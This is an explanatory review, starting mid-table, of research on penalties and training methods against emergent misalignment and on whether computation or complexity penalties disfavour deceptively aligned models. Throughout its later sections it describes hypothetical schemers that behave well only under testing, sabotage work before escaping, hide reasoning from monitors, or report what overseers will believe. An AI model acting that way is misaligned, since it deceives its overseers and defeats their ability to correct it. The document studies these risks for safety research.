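| None | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| On the output | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| On g | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output penalty halves harmfulness on all questions. The penalty on g removes the broad harm and still lets the model fit its examples exactly, but only a developer who knows what g does would think of penalising it.

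### Directions and features

A model's internal state consists of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 of them at each layer for every token. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, but some concepts correspond to a particular combination of activations, called a direction. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. For example, persona steering used a direction linked to "evil" answers.

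A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that finds many directions at once. It converts the activations h into a much longer list of non-negative numbers z, most of them zero, from which it can approximately rebuild h:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each dₖ is a fixed direction, and zₖ measures how strongly feature k is present at the token. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features, so a penalty on 20 of them leaves nearly all of them unpenalised.

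### Choosing features by steering

In *BLOCK-EM* (ICML 2026), Ustaomeroglu and Qu propose a way to choose these features and a penalty that holds them in place. They fine-tune a safe model on bad financial advice to make a misaligned copy, then run both models on 44 general prompts designed to reveal misalignment. They measure how much each feature's average value at layer 20 (of 32) changes from the safe model to the copy, and keep the 250 features that rise most and the 250 that fall most.

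A feature can change during fine-tuning without causing any harm, so they then test each candidate by steering. They push the safe model along the feature's direction to see whether this induces misalignment, and push the misaligned model the opposite way to see whether this repairs it. The score is

(rise in the safe model's misalignment) + (fall in the misaligned model's misalignment)

For example, if steering raises misalignment from 0% to 20% in the safe model and lowers it from 40% to 25% in the other, the feature scores 35 points.

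Strong steering can also make a model produce nonsense, which would look like a successful repair. So Ustaomeroglu and Qu try a range of strengths for each of the best 80 or so candidates and use the largest one that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent. They then rank the candidates again at these strengths and keep 20.

The choice of features matters. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 that had changed most reduced it only partly.

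### A penalty in one direction

The developer then fine-tunes the safe model again, keeping a frozen copy for comparison. Let zₖ be a feature's value in the model under training and zₖ⁰ its value in the frozen copy on the same text. Training minimises

loss + λ × average over answer tokens of [ Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)² + Σ max(0, zₖ⁰ − zₖ)² ]

where the first sum covers the chosen features that rise with misalignment and the second covers those that fall. Here is an example with four features at one token.

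| Feature | Change with misalignment | Frozen copy | Model under training | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.09 |
| B | Rises | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | Falls | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| D | Falls | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |

The total penalty is 0.25. B and D have changed more than A, but away from misalignment, so they add nothing to it. A penalty on movement in both directions would be 0.77. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried a wide range of values for λ. At λ = 13,000, for example, a harmful rise of 0.01 in one feature on every token adds 1.3 to the loss.

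Assigning the features to the two sums at random made the penalty much less effective, and so did using only one of the sums.

### Results after one pass through the data

Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on datasets of deliberately bad advice or vulnerable code, each with 5,900 examples. They measured emergent misalignment on 29 general prompts that they had not used to choose the features. Two other language models graded the answers.

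With the financial data, 40% of general answers were misaligned without a penalty. This fell to 21% at λ = 1,000 and 2.8% at λ = 100,000, but at the higher strength 12% of answers were incoherent. The penalty acts only on layers up to the 20th, so the later layers can adapt around it. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those later layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence hardly changed.

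They then reused the 20 features from the financial data in six domains. At λ = 13,000, emergent misalignment fell by 93% on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the target task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. With changes of this size, a model that started with 40% misaligned answers and 90% success on its task would end with 2.8% misaligned answers and about 86% success. The target task was to give the bad advice in the training data, so the models largely kept this narrow behaviour while losing most of the broader misalignment.

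The transfer between domains is useful because a company could find the features once and apply the penalty to customer data it has never seen. Repeating the whole procedure on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B also substantially reduced misalignment. But the test used only 29 prompts, and each transfer result averages two training runs.

Some of the paper's claims for larger sets of features need more caution. With 42 features at λ = 10,000, it reports the improvement on the target task as 40.37% in one place and 24.65% in another, and its figures for misalignment and incoherence also differ. Misalignment fell by at least 95% in every version, but the size of the gain on the target task is unclear.

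Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared their method with a KL penalty, inoculation prompting and steering, and found that their method gave the best trade-off between limiting misalignment and performing well on the target task.

### How misalignment returned

All these results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. At λ = 3,000, about 32% of general answers were misaligned after two passes. With 64 examples per update, two passes take only about 185 updates, so a developer could reach this point in a fairly short fine-tuning run.

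The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the 20 features had not moved back in the harmful direction. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations: the features' meaning had changed, the later layers had learned to work around the penalty, or the model was using other features at layer 20.

Their evidence that the features' meanings did not change is fairly weak. The autoencoder could still rebuild the activations well, which suggests that its features still describe them. However, good overall reconstruction does not show that each feature still has the same effect on behaviour.

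The evidence about later layers is better. Misalignment still returned when they froze every layer after the 20th, so changes in those layers were not necessary. They also tested the model in which misalignment had returned by replacing its layer 20 activations with the safe model's for each token it generated. Misaligned answers fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The later layers kept their fine-tuned weights during this test, so those weights could not produce the misalignment without a signal from layer 20 or below.

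The remaining explanation is that misalignment had returned through other features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on that model and found 20 features at layer 20 that could still induce and repair misalignment. They were weaker on average, with a steering score of 14 points compared with 24 for the original set, but evidently enough of them remained for the model to become misaligned again.

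Penalising a combined set of 100 features from both searches kept misalignment consistently lower over several passes, but only partly restored the original effect. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the new features, because larger sets generally suppress more misalignment anyway. Larger sets also tend to reduce performance on the target task, and can make training unstable when λ is large. Moving the penalty to the last layer was much less effective, although the autoencoder for that layer came from a slightly different version of the model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest penalising several layers at once or adjusting λ during training.

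A simpler response is to stop training early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that, in the runs where fine-tuning on insecure code led to emergent misalignment, models had learned an average of 93% of the task before the misalignment appeared, though in one run the model had learned only 75%. The developer would have to test the model repeatedly during training to know when to stop.

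### Removing or supplying the trait during training

Other methods also rely on knowing something about the unwanted behaviour beforehand, but they change the model or its updates during training instead of adding a penalty.

| Method | What the developer needs beforehand | Change during training | Change before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation | Directions for the unwanted concept | Remove these directions from the activations | Stop removing them |
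| Preventative steering | A direction for the unwanted trait | Add this direction to the activations | Stop adding it |
| Inoculation adapter | Examples that show the trait | Attach extra weights that already produce it | Discard these weights |
| Gradient routing | Labels for some of the unwanted data | Let this data update only a chosen part of the network | Delete that part |

Adding a harmful direction during training may seem odd. Suppose the model fits its training data best when its activations have a component of 4 along that direction, and the component starts at 0.

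| During training | What the weights learn to supply | Component after release |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 4 |
| Add 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Remove the component | 0 | 0 |

Adding 3 along this direction leaves less for the weights to learn. Subtracting 3 makes the weights compensate, and the compensation remains in the model after the steering stops. Removing the component altogether stops whatever the weights supply along this direction from affecting the loss, so there is no gradient to change it.

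Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes directions in this way. For a direction u of length 1, it replaces the activations h with

h − (h·u)u

The directions were found by applying interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, to the model's activations. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report that the method reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* rates the method's trade-off above that of early stopping, but notes that the method needs separate interpretability work for every model.

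Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran a similar test on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights. Nadaf found the directions to remove by giving the model identical answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and comparing the activations. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

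However, the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice that the data taught, with its score for this behaviour falling from 0.902 to zero. That score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it would fall whenever the model became better behaved overall. Even so, the test does not show that this kind of ablation can separate the broad behaviour from the narrow one. Nadaf's paper is a single-author preprint that tests only one model.

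Preventative steering, from Chen and colleagues (2025), uses a persona vector, which is the difference between the model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. The developer therefore has to name the trait and get the model to display it. Kaczér and colleagues' persona steering works the same way.

The direction of the push matters. Drake and Eberstadt steered a Qwen2.5 model away from its misaligned persona while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. Broad misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%, as we would expect from the "subtract 3" row. The result held over three random seeds, and steering along random directions didn't raise misalignment.

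Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the persona's direction works when the persona is a shortcut for learning a covertly harmful task, such as writing insecure code, but can backfire when the training data are openly harmful. However, Nadaf found that removing the directions prevented misalignment from openly bad advice. This suggests a narrower conclusion, that the harm may come from pushing the component below zero and not from removing it, although the two experiments used different fine-tuning methods.

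### Inoculation adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a frozen model. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, first train one on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They attach it, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the actual task. If W stands for the original weights, the model uses

during training: W + trait adapter + task adapter

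after release: W + task adapter

The trait adapter already accounts for the unwanted part of the data, so training pushes the task adapter less towards learning it. Trait adapters trained on unrelated text worked about as well as those trained on matching text, so the trait examples don't have to resemble the task. An adapter with random weights had no effect.

Riché and colleagues criticise experiments that try to keep a narrow harmful behaviour and remove its broad version, as the BLOCK-EM experiments do. A method can do well on such a test by limiting all generalisation, which developers rarely want. Riché and colleagues instead paired a wanted trait with an unwanted one and tested whether only the wanted one generalised. For example, they translated dangerous advice about extreme sports into French and tried to teach a model to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

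They compared adapters with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, concept ablation and a KL penalty in nine such experiments, but did not compare them with BLOCK-EM. On average, the basic adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Versions that learned when to apply the adapter kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. Together, the adapters offered better trade-offs than the other methods, but the uncertainty is too large to say by how much.

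Adapters have the clearest advantage over inoculation prompts when a prompt can't produce the behaviour. In one experiment, the training answers were in French, encoded with a letter-shifting cipher. The model could not write in this cipher on request, so an inoculation prompt could not elicit the cipher and failed to prevent the model from learning it. With an adapter, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, although its training answers contained no ordinary French.

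Inoculation prompting can also leave a trait hidden behind a trigger. A model trained with a prompt that describes an evil assistant can show the trait again even when it is told "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". Riché and colleagues found no new triggers of this kind for the basic adapter in three experiments, but they found some for the more flexible versions. An automated search also found none for the basic adapter, which they regard as weak evidence that none exist.

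### Keeping unwanted knowledge in a removable part

Gradient routing is an earlier method that confines what the model learns to a part of the network that the developer can delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply gradients by a mask that depends on the training example:

update = −step size × mask × gradient

In the simplest case, the mask is 1 for the chosen part and 0 elsewhere. The developer therefore has to choose the part and label at least some of the data before training.

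Cloud and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, trying to remove its ability to predict stories that mentioned forests or trees. When they labelled only some of these stories, deleting the chosen part of the model removed more of the ability than leaving the labelled stories out of training. The model also became worse at predicting other stories.

They attribute the success with incomplete labels to "absorption". Once the chosen part has learned features from the labelled stories, those features also help with the unlabelled ones, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn them.

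In another experiment, an agent on a grid was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The trainers could only sometimes see which one it had reached, and the agent could tell when they would see. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided ghosts when the trainers could see and went to nearby ghosts when they couldn't. Cloud and colleagues used the observed episodes to train separate modules for diamonds and ghosts, then kept only the diamond module. When the trainers could see the outcome in 5% of episodes, this worked about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight. However, the grid had only 25 squares, and the method works only if the agent still behaves sensibly without the ghost module.

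*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, less disruptive version. It also switches off the removable part when the model trains on data known to be harmless, so the rest learns to work without it. Examples that may or may not be harmful can update the whole model. In a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, this gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering out the biology articles did. Learning general knowledge took about 6% more computation.

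Restoring the lost biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million after a standard method for removing knowledge from a finished model. It also took 92 million after strict data filtering, so the removal was about as durable as leaving biology and related subjects out of the training data. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to existing mixture-of-experts models by moving hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove.

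### Routes that the developer has not found

BLOCK-EM, concept ablation, preventative steering, inoculation adapters and gradient routing act only on the route that the developer has identified, so the model can still learn the unwanted behaviour by another. Suppose the model with weights g and d also has a weight h that adds to harmfulness on every question. Its harmfulness is then 2g + h + d on legal questions and 2g + h on all others. If the developer penalises only g, training from zero with very small steps ends at g = 0, h = 0.5 and d = 0.5. Harmfulness on non-legal questions is then 0.5, even though the penalty is zero.

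Something similar seems to have happened when misalignment returned under BLOCK-EM. A developer who monitored only the 20 chosen features would have seen nothing wrong. The penalty's value shows whether training respected the constraint, not whether the model is safe.

Removing a direction from the weights after training can fail in a similar way. When Nadaf did this, the same amount of steering still made the model misaligned, and about 97% of the harmful direction reappeared in the activations.

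The developer doesn't need to identify every harmful example. BLOCK-EM's features worked across domains, inoculation adapters worked with unrelated examples of a trait, and absorption helped gradient routing when labels were missing. But in all these experiments, the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to prevent and could produce or label examples of it.

Deceptive alignment would be a much harder case. BLOCK-EM needs a misaligned model to compare with the safe one, and it chooses features by whether steering them changes visible misbehaviour. This search would find very little in a model that behaves well whenever researchers test it. Researchers could deliberately train a deceptive model for the comparison, but a model that became deceptive in ordinary training might rely on different features.

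## Penalising computation or complexity to disfavour deception

A model that behaves well whenever anyone tests it gives a developer no examples of deception to build a penalty from. Some researchers have therefore looked for a property that all deceptive models would share, such as the extra computation that deception requires, which developers could penalise without examples. Whether this would work depends on how deceptive models compare with aligned ones on that property, and the arguments on both sides are mostly theoretical.

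### Why rewards cannot separate the two models

*Deceptive Alignment* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of deceptive alignment. It describes a model that has its own goal, comes to represent the training objective, and learns that training will modify it if it scores poorly. If its goal concerns what happens after training, the model can protect that goal by scoring well, so it behaves well until it can safely stop.

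Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, distinguishes deceptive alignment from ordinary dishonesty. For example, a model that has often seen people make a certain programming mistake may reproduce it even though it could write the correct code, but it has no further purpose in doing so. He borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a company and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some want to please the child, and some, who correspond to deceptively aligned models, want the company for themselves.

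Let a(x) be the aligned model's output on input x, and d(x) the deceptive model's. If a(x) = d(x) on every training input, any reward calculated from the outputs is the same for both. With a penalty added, the difference between their training objectives is

λ × (penalty of the aligned model − penalty of the deceptive model)

so only a penalty on something other than the outputs can favour one of them.

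The two-weight model had a similar problem because several solutions fitted the training example (1, 2). Adding (1, 0) to the training data would have solved it. But a deceptive model would also answer (1, 0) correctly if it recognised the example as part of training. A developer can give a model fake opportunities to misbehave, and Hubinger expects this to catch some early deceptive models. He doubts that training on the failures would fix these models, because making a model more cautious about when to act is a smaller change than replacing its goal.

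### Whether the path of training matters

Training is highly path dependent if runs on the same data can produce very different models because of what happens during training. With low path dependence, similar runs converge on much the same solution. Hubinger treats these as two ends of a range, considers deception in both cases, and leans slightly towards low path dependence.

For high path dependence, he cites copies of BERT, an early language model, that generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. For low path dependence, he cites grokking and the work by Mingard and colleagues comparing gradient descent with random sampling. Ungrokking is arguably better evidence than grokking, because the networks lost the general rule even though they had already found it.

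The answer probably depends on the training settings. Das and colleagues found that the scale of the starting weights strongly affected test accuracy under slow SGD, but hardly affected it with a penalty on squared weights. They tested image classifiers, and accuracy is a much cruder property than a model's goal.

Hubinger's argument for high path dependence assumes that training is hard and varied enough that a model can score well only if it fully understands the objective. Early in training, the model follows rough substitutes for the objective. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand edge learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Training can then improve the model in three ways.

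| Result | What directs the model's behaviour | What training has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Internal alignment | The objective itself | Every detail of the objective |
| Corrigible alignment | A pointer to whatever the developers want | What the pointer refers to |
| Deceptive alignment | Some other long-term goal | Only that the goal extends beyond training |

Internal alignment requires many small corrections with diminishing returns. Once the substitute goal fails on only one example in 1,000, the other 999 do nothing to correct it. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning about the world, including how its own training works. Hubinger thinks the substitute is unlikely to become perfect before the model understands its training.

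A pointer to the objective has similar difficulties because it can pick out the wrong thing. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but it will follow a person if it sees the person first. Training has to find and correct each such mistake. To produce deception, training only has to turn an existing short-term goal into a long-term one. The model then plans to do whatever training rewards, using everything it knows about the objective. In Hubinger's account, this change to the goal is small and has a large, immediate benefit, so gradient descent tends to make it.

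After that, every long-term goal produces the same behaviour in training, so the gradient of the loss no longer changes the goal. Hubinger notes that regularisation could still change it, just as only a penalty could shrink the component along (2, −1) in the two-weight model. But a weight penalty would favour goals that require smaller weights, and those goals need not be better for people.

The weakest step is the claim that lengthening a goal is a small change. That is true if the network stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it, but if the goal is spread across thousands of situation-specific habits, changing it could mean changing most of them.

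### Shorter but slower

With low path dependence, only the properties of the finished model matter. Hubinger considers two of them, simplicity and speed. Simplicity is the length of the shortest program that does what the model does, and speed is how much computation that program takes to run.

To compare lengths, he imagines a model as a description of the world, a procedure for planning, and a goal. All three kinds of model need roughly the same first two parts, so they differ only in the goal. An internally aligned model has to specify the whole training objective, and a corrigibly aligned one has to specify a pointer to it. A deceptive model can use the shortest possible long-term goal, however complex the training objective is. So simplicity favours deception when the objective is complex.

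Penalising computation favours aligned models, which can start on the task directly. A deceptive model first has to work out that its goal gives it a reason to do well in training, and then what doing well involves.

We can combine the two as

score = description length + μ × running time

where μ is the penalty strength for time and training favours the lowest score. Take an aligned model with a length of 120 bits and a running time of 40 steps, and a deceptive one with a length of 100 bits and a running time of 60 steps. These numbers are invented. The aligned model wins when

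120 + 40μ < 100 + 60μ

which means that μ must be greater than 1. In general, μ must exceed the bits that deception saves divided by the steps it adds.

If each extra bit halves a model's probability, then at μ = 0 the deceptive model is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as the aligned one. Hubinger describes the developer as being a certain number of bits "underwater". He thinks a modest change to training might make up 10 bits, while 10,000 could require a fundamentally different kind of training, and he does not know which figure is closer to the actual gap.

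### What a speed penalty costs

A strong enough time penalty also favours less capable models. Suppose a weaker model is 90 bits long and takes 10 steps, but fails on the hardest tasks. Those failures add a loss equivalent to 70 bits, so its total score is 160 + 10μ.

| μ | Aligned | Deceptive | Weaker | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 | 160 | Deceptive |
| 0.5 | 140 | 130 | 165 | Deceptive |
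| 1 | 160 | 160 | 170 | Aligned and deceptive tie |
| 1.2 | 168 | 172 | 172 | Aligned |
| 2 | 200 | 220 | 180 | Weaker |

The aligned model has the lowest score only when μ is between 1 and about 1.33. If the failures add 40 bits instead of 70, the aligned model never has the lowest score. The deceptive model has it up to μ = 0.6, and the weaker model has it above that.

Hubinger thinks real training is closer to the second case and calls speed bias "extremely uncompetitive". His main evidence is double descent, in which a model's test error can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again as the model gets larger. In the translation experiment he discusses, the peak comes at about the size where the model first fits its training data, so a developer who chose the smallest model that fits would get the worst one. Hubinger concludes that favouring simple programs works better on real-world data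 than favouring fast ones.

However, this experiment varied the network's size, not its running time. The two can vary separately, since a looped transformer can have few weights and still run for many steps, while a wide, shallow network has many weights but few sequential steps. Double descent is a good reason not to choose the smallest possible network, but it is weaker evidence against a moderate penalty on unnecessary steps.

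### Storing the objective or working it out again

The case for speed penalties depends on distinguishing two kinds of deceptive model. One stores only a simple goal and works out the training objective each time it runs. The other also stores the training objective, follows it by default, and checks whether it has left training. The table breaks down the lengths from the invented example.

| Model | What it stores, in bits | Length | Running time |
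|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Shared machinery (90), training objective (30) | 120 | 40 |
| Deceptive, works out the objective | Shared machinery (90), simple goal (5), link from goal to training (5) | 100 | 60 |
| Deceptive, stores the objective | Shared machinery (90), training objective (30), simple goal (5), check (5) | 130 | 42 |

The last model is both longer and slower than the aligned one, so it is penalised more at every value of μ. Only the model that works out the objective can have a lower penalty than the aligned model, but it has to repeat that work on every input, whereas the aligned model is penalised for storage only once. Supporters of speed penalties argue that storing a frequently used fact usually adds less to the penalty than deriving it again, so a moderate μ may be enough to favour the aligned model.

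The result therefore depends on how long the derivation takes. A capable model may need to understand its situation anyway, and could then derive the training objective with little extra computation. If deception added one step instead of 20, μ would have to exceed 20. A model with a memory that lasts between tasks could also do the reasoning once and store its conclusion. The division into shared machinery and a replaceable goal may be unrealistic, although that objection also weakens the argument that deceptive models are simpler.

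A penalty on average computation time can favour an honest model when a limit on the maximum does not. Suppose an honest model takes 2, 4, 6 and 10 steps on four tasks, and a deceptive one takes 5, 7, 9 and 10. A limit of 10 steps allows both, but a penalty on the average favours the honest model, which averages 5.5 steps against 7.75. An ordinary transformer imposes only a limit, because it runs all its layers for every token even when fewer would be enough.

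A developer could penalise average computation time by letting the network answer from an early layer and adding a penalty for using later ones, or by letting it run repeatedly and adding a penalty for each run. A model that was already deceptive might hold back part of the answer in its early layers to gain more time. Hubinger expects an average-time penalty to make deception depend on the input. Deception wastes time on easy inputs, which have a short route to the answer, but it may still be the easiest solution on inputs that need long reasoning.

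Training can also penalise each token of written reasoning. Hubinger suggests that the pressure to keep a chain of thought short might disfavour deception. But it could also teach the model to do more of its reasoning within each forward pass, where monitors can't read it.

### Fast programs that search for other programs

An earlier hope was that a strong enough speed penalty would rule out deception completely. Paul Christiano conjectured that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves deception, because a program with unnecessary steps can't be the fastest. Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) studies this conjecture using minimal circuits, which perform a task with the fewest basic operations possible, regardless of their depth.

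Hubinger's counterexample is a circuit that itself does machine learning. Suppose solving each task directly takes 50 operations, while a general learning procedure that can handle every task takes 5,000. With more than 100 tasks, the learning procedure is smaller than a collection of direct solutions. The smallest circuit would then search for a suitable model each time and run whatever it found. If the quickest way to search is to look for simple models, and simple models are sometimes deceptive, the circuit will sometimes run a deceptive model.

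To state this formally, let Vᵢ(C) be the reward that circuit C earns on task i. Suppose C is the smallest circuit that satisfies

(V₁(C) + V₂(C) + … + Vₙ(C)) / n ≥ p

and that it runs a deceptive model on one of the n tasks. Now build a single environment that picks one of the tasks at random at the start. The expected reward in this environment is the same average, so C is also the smallest circuit that achieves p there. It behaves deceptively whenever the environment picks the bad task.

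The penalty applies to the circuit but not to the models it finds, because a fast search doesn't necessarily favour fast models. To penalise those models too, the developer would have to make the circuit apply the same penalty in its search. Hubinger leaves open how to do that.

Replies to the post raised a serious objection. People use machine learning because they can't write down a direct solution to problems such as image recognition, but a direct solution might still be faster, and the smallest circuit would then contain that solution rather than the search that found it. Hubinger answers that a direct solution has to cover every case, which takes a lot of computation when there are enough of them. For example, it is hard to see what would beat something like gradient descent at finding the minimum of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The critic accepted that a table of answers would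 be too large, but still expected a combination of good rules of thumb to beat learning.

Another reply pointed out that the proof would work equally well for any property, not just deception, and shows only that the question about many tasks is equivalent to the question about one. The conclusion that deceptive minimal circuits exist therefore rests on the assumption that some realistic set of tasks makes the smallest circuit search for models and find a deceptive one. If this assumption is right, a time penalty cannot guarantee safety by itself, though it might still make deception less likely.

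### Penalties on dishonest reporting

Even a model without a hidden goal can mislead people. An AI that guards a diamond might learn that its owners judge it by the camera images, and fool the cameras. It isn't hiding its goals, so an argument based on the extra computation or complexity needed to hide them doesn't apply.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. In their main example, one network, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if an AI takes certain actions to protect a diamond. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers train the reporter on answers that people have checked.

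Two reporters fit this training data. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports what it finds. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer. They disagree if a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake. Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that favours the translator in every case they can imagine, so they reject a proposal if they find a single plausible counterexample.

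They first consider penalising complexity. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary between human concepts and the predictor's. But the dictionary can grow as the predictor's concepts become more detailed, while the simulator stays the same size because it depends only on how people think. Suppose the simulator takes 1,000 bits and the translator takes 200 for each level of detail between human concepts and the predictor's. If the predictor models the world as molecules, three levels down, the translator takes 600 bits and the penalty favours it. If the predictor's concepts are six levels down, the translator takes 1,200 bits and the penalty favours the simulator.

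A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness, since the translator may have to read a very large number of internal values to answer one question. But the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, whereas the simulator has to start from the video. The translator's advantage would therefore be greatest on questions that are hard for the simulator. Christiano and colleagues find this more hopeful than the complexity penalty, but they don't know how to build training data with enough of these questions. Some hard questions, such as those that depend on breaking a code, would not help because neither reporter can answer them.

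They then try more specific penalties. One penalises the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the values it reads. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out whether the thief takes the diamond, while the simulator seems to need the finished video. The counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the theft will happen. A reporter that answers as soon as either is clear will say "safe" early and receive a lower penalty than the translator.

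Christiano and colleagues propose another penalty, on reporters that work with many predictors. A dictionary works with only one predictor, while the simulator works with any predictor that produces a video. A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by checking whether it has the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it doesn't. The check is easy if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of many atoms that all obey the same laws would. Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising answers that are inconsistent across different inputs, but a bad reporter could learn to look consistent.

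Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on proposals submitted by other people, adds a counterexample in which a reporter uses the predictor's internal state only as a source of random numbers, to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible given the video. Its answers depend on the internal state but do not translate it. When the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator, this reporter is too. No positive μ can then favour the translator, because the translator does worse on both parts of the score.

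These counterexamples show that the penalties can fail, not that they usually would. Some involve predictors unlike any that exist. The counterexamples are most useful for showing what the penalties depend on. Penalising complexity works only if honest answers are simple given what the model has already learned, and penalising computation time works only if dishonest answers require a lot of extra computation.

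### How large the differences might be

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) tries to estimate the two quantities for deceptive models, which he calls schemers. To estimate simplicity, he starts from the concepts a language model already represents. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters. A schemer that left honesty out of its goal would therefore save at most 0.0001% of the total.

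Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs to understand honesty to imitate it. An aligned model needs only to point to a concept that both models already have. Carlsmith considers a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a quadrillion), where 50 bits are enough to label each one. If each bit takes one parameter, the aligned model's pointer takes at most about 50 more parameters than the schemer's. He warns that the details of this argument are uncertain.

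To estimate how much scheming slows a model, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs 10,000 steps in sequence. If a schemer uses ten of those steps to decide to do well in training, it loses 0.1% of its computation, which is 1,000 times the larger estimate of the share of parameters it saves. So training would favour the aligned model if losing 1% of computation mattered more than a thousandth as much as losing 1% of parameters.

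Carlsmith's best guess is therefore that the extra reasoning outweighs the simpler goal. He also says both effects could easily be too small to matter compared with arbitrary choices, such as when the developer stops training, and he lists reasons the calculation might not apply. A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, or remember its decision from one pass to the next. The extra reasoning might also need its own parameters, which would make the schemer less simple as well as slower.

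Comparing these quantities as percentages can be misleading. If a model's probability halves with each extra bit, as Hubinger's way of counting implies, 50 extra bits make it a quadrillion times less likely, even though 50 parameters are a negligible share of a trillion. The two disagree mainly about how strongly training responds to small differences in length. Mingard's work on random networks found a roughly exponential relation like this, but for networks with true-or-false inputs, not for goals in a language model.

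How much computation deception takes also depends on what developers do. Carlsmith thinks a schemer may find it easy to decide to do well in training, but would find it much harder to tell a real opportunity from a trap if people monitored it closely and kept setting traps. Sabotaging its work before it escaped would require further reasoning about how to avoid discovery. In the invented example, if better monitoring raises the deceptive model's running time from 60 steps to 80, the aligned model wins from μ = 0.5 instead of μ = 1. So monitoring could make a weaker speed penalty sufficient, even if it never caught the model.

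### Whether counting models says anything

Much of the case for expecting deception rests on the simpler idea that many goals would lead a model to behave well in training for strategic reasons, while few goals are ones the developer wants. On this view, a model that does well in training is more likely to be behaving well strategically than to have a goal the developer wants. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise.

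Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A function that fits the examples can give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the remaining pairs, and only one is right. Almost every function that fits the examples is therefore useless on the remaining pairs, yet trained networks generalise to them.

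Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who searched for such functions by rewarding networks for doing poorly on held-out data. They found networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing would give 50%. Many of these networks lay close to the solution that ordinary SGD found, which scored 98.5%.

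This refutes any argument that counts all solutions as equally likely. Commenters on the essay defended a version that weights solutions by simplicity. Suppose a general rule for addition takes 20 bits and a million functions that memorise the examples take 60 bits each. If probability halves with each bit, the general rule is still about a million times as likely as all those functions together. The weighted count predicts that networks generalise, and it can still favour deception if deceptive goals are shorter. But the lengths of the goals then matter far more than their number, so the dispute again depends on the quantities that Carlsmith tried to estimate.

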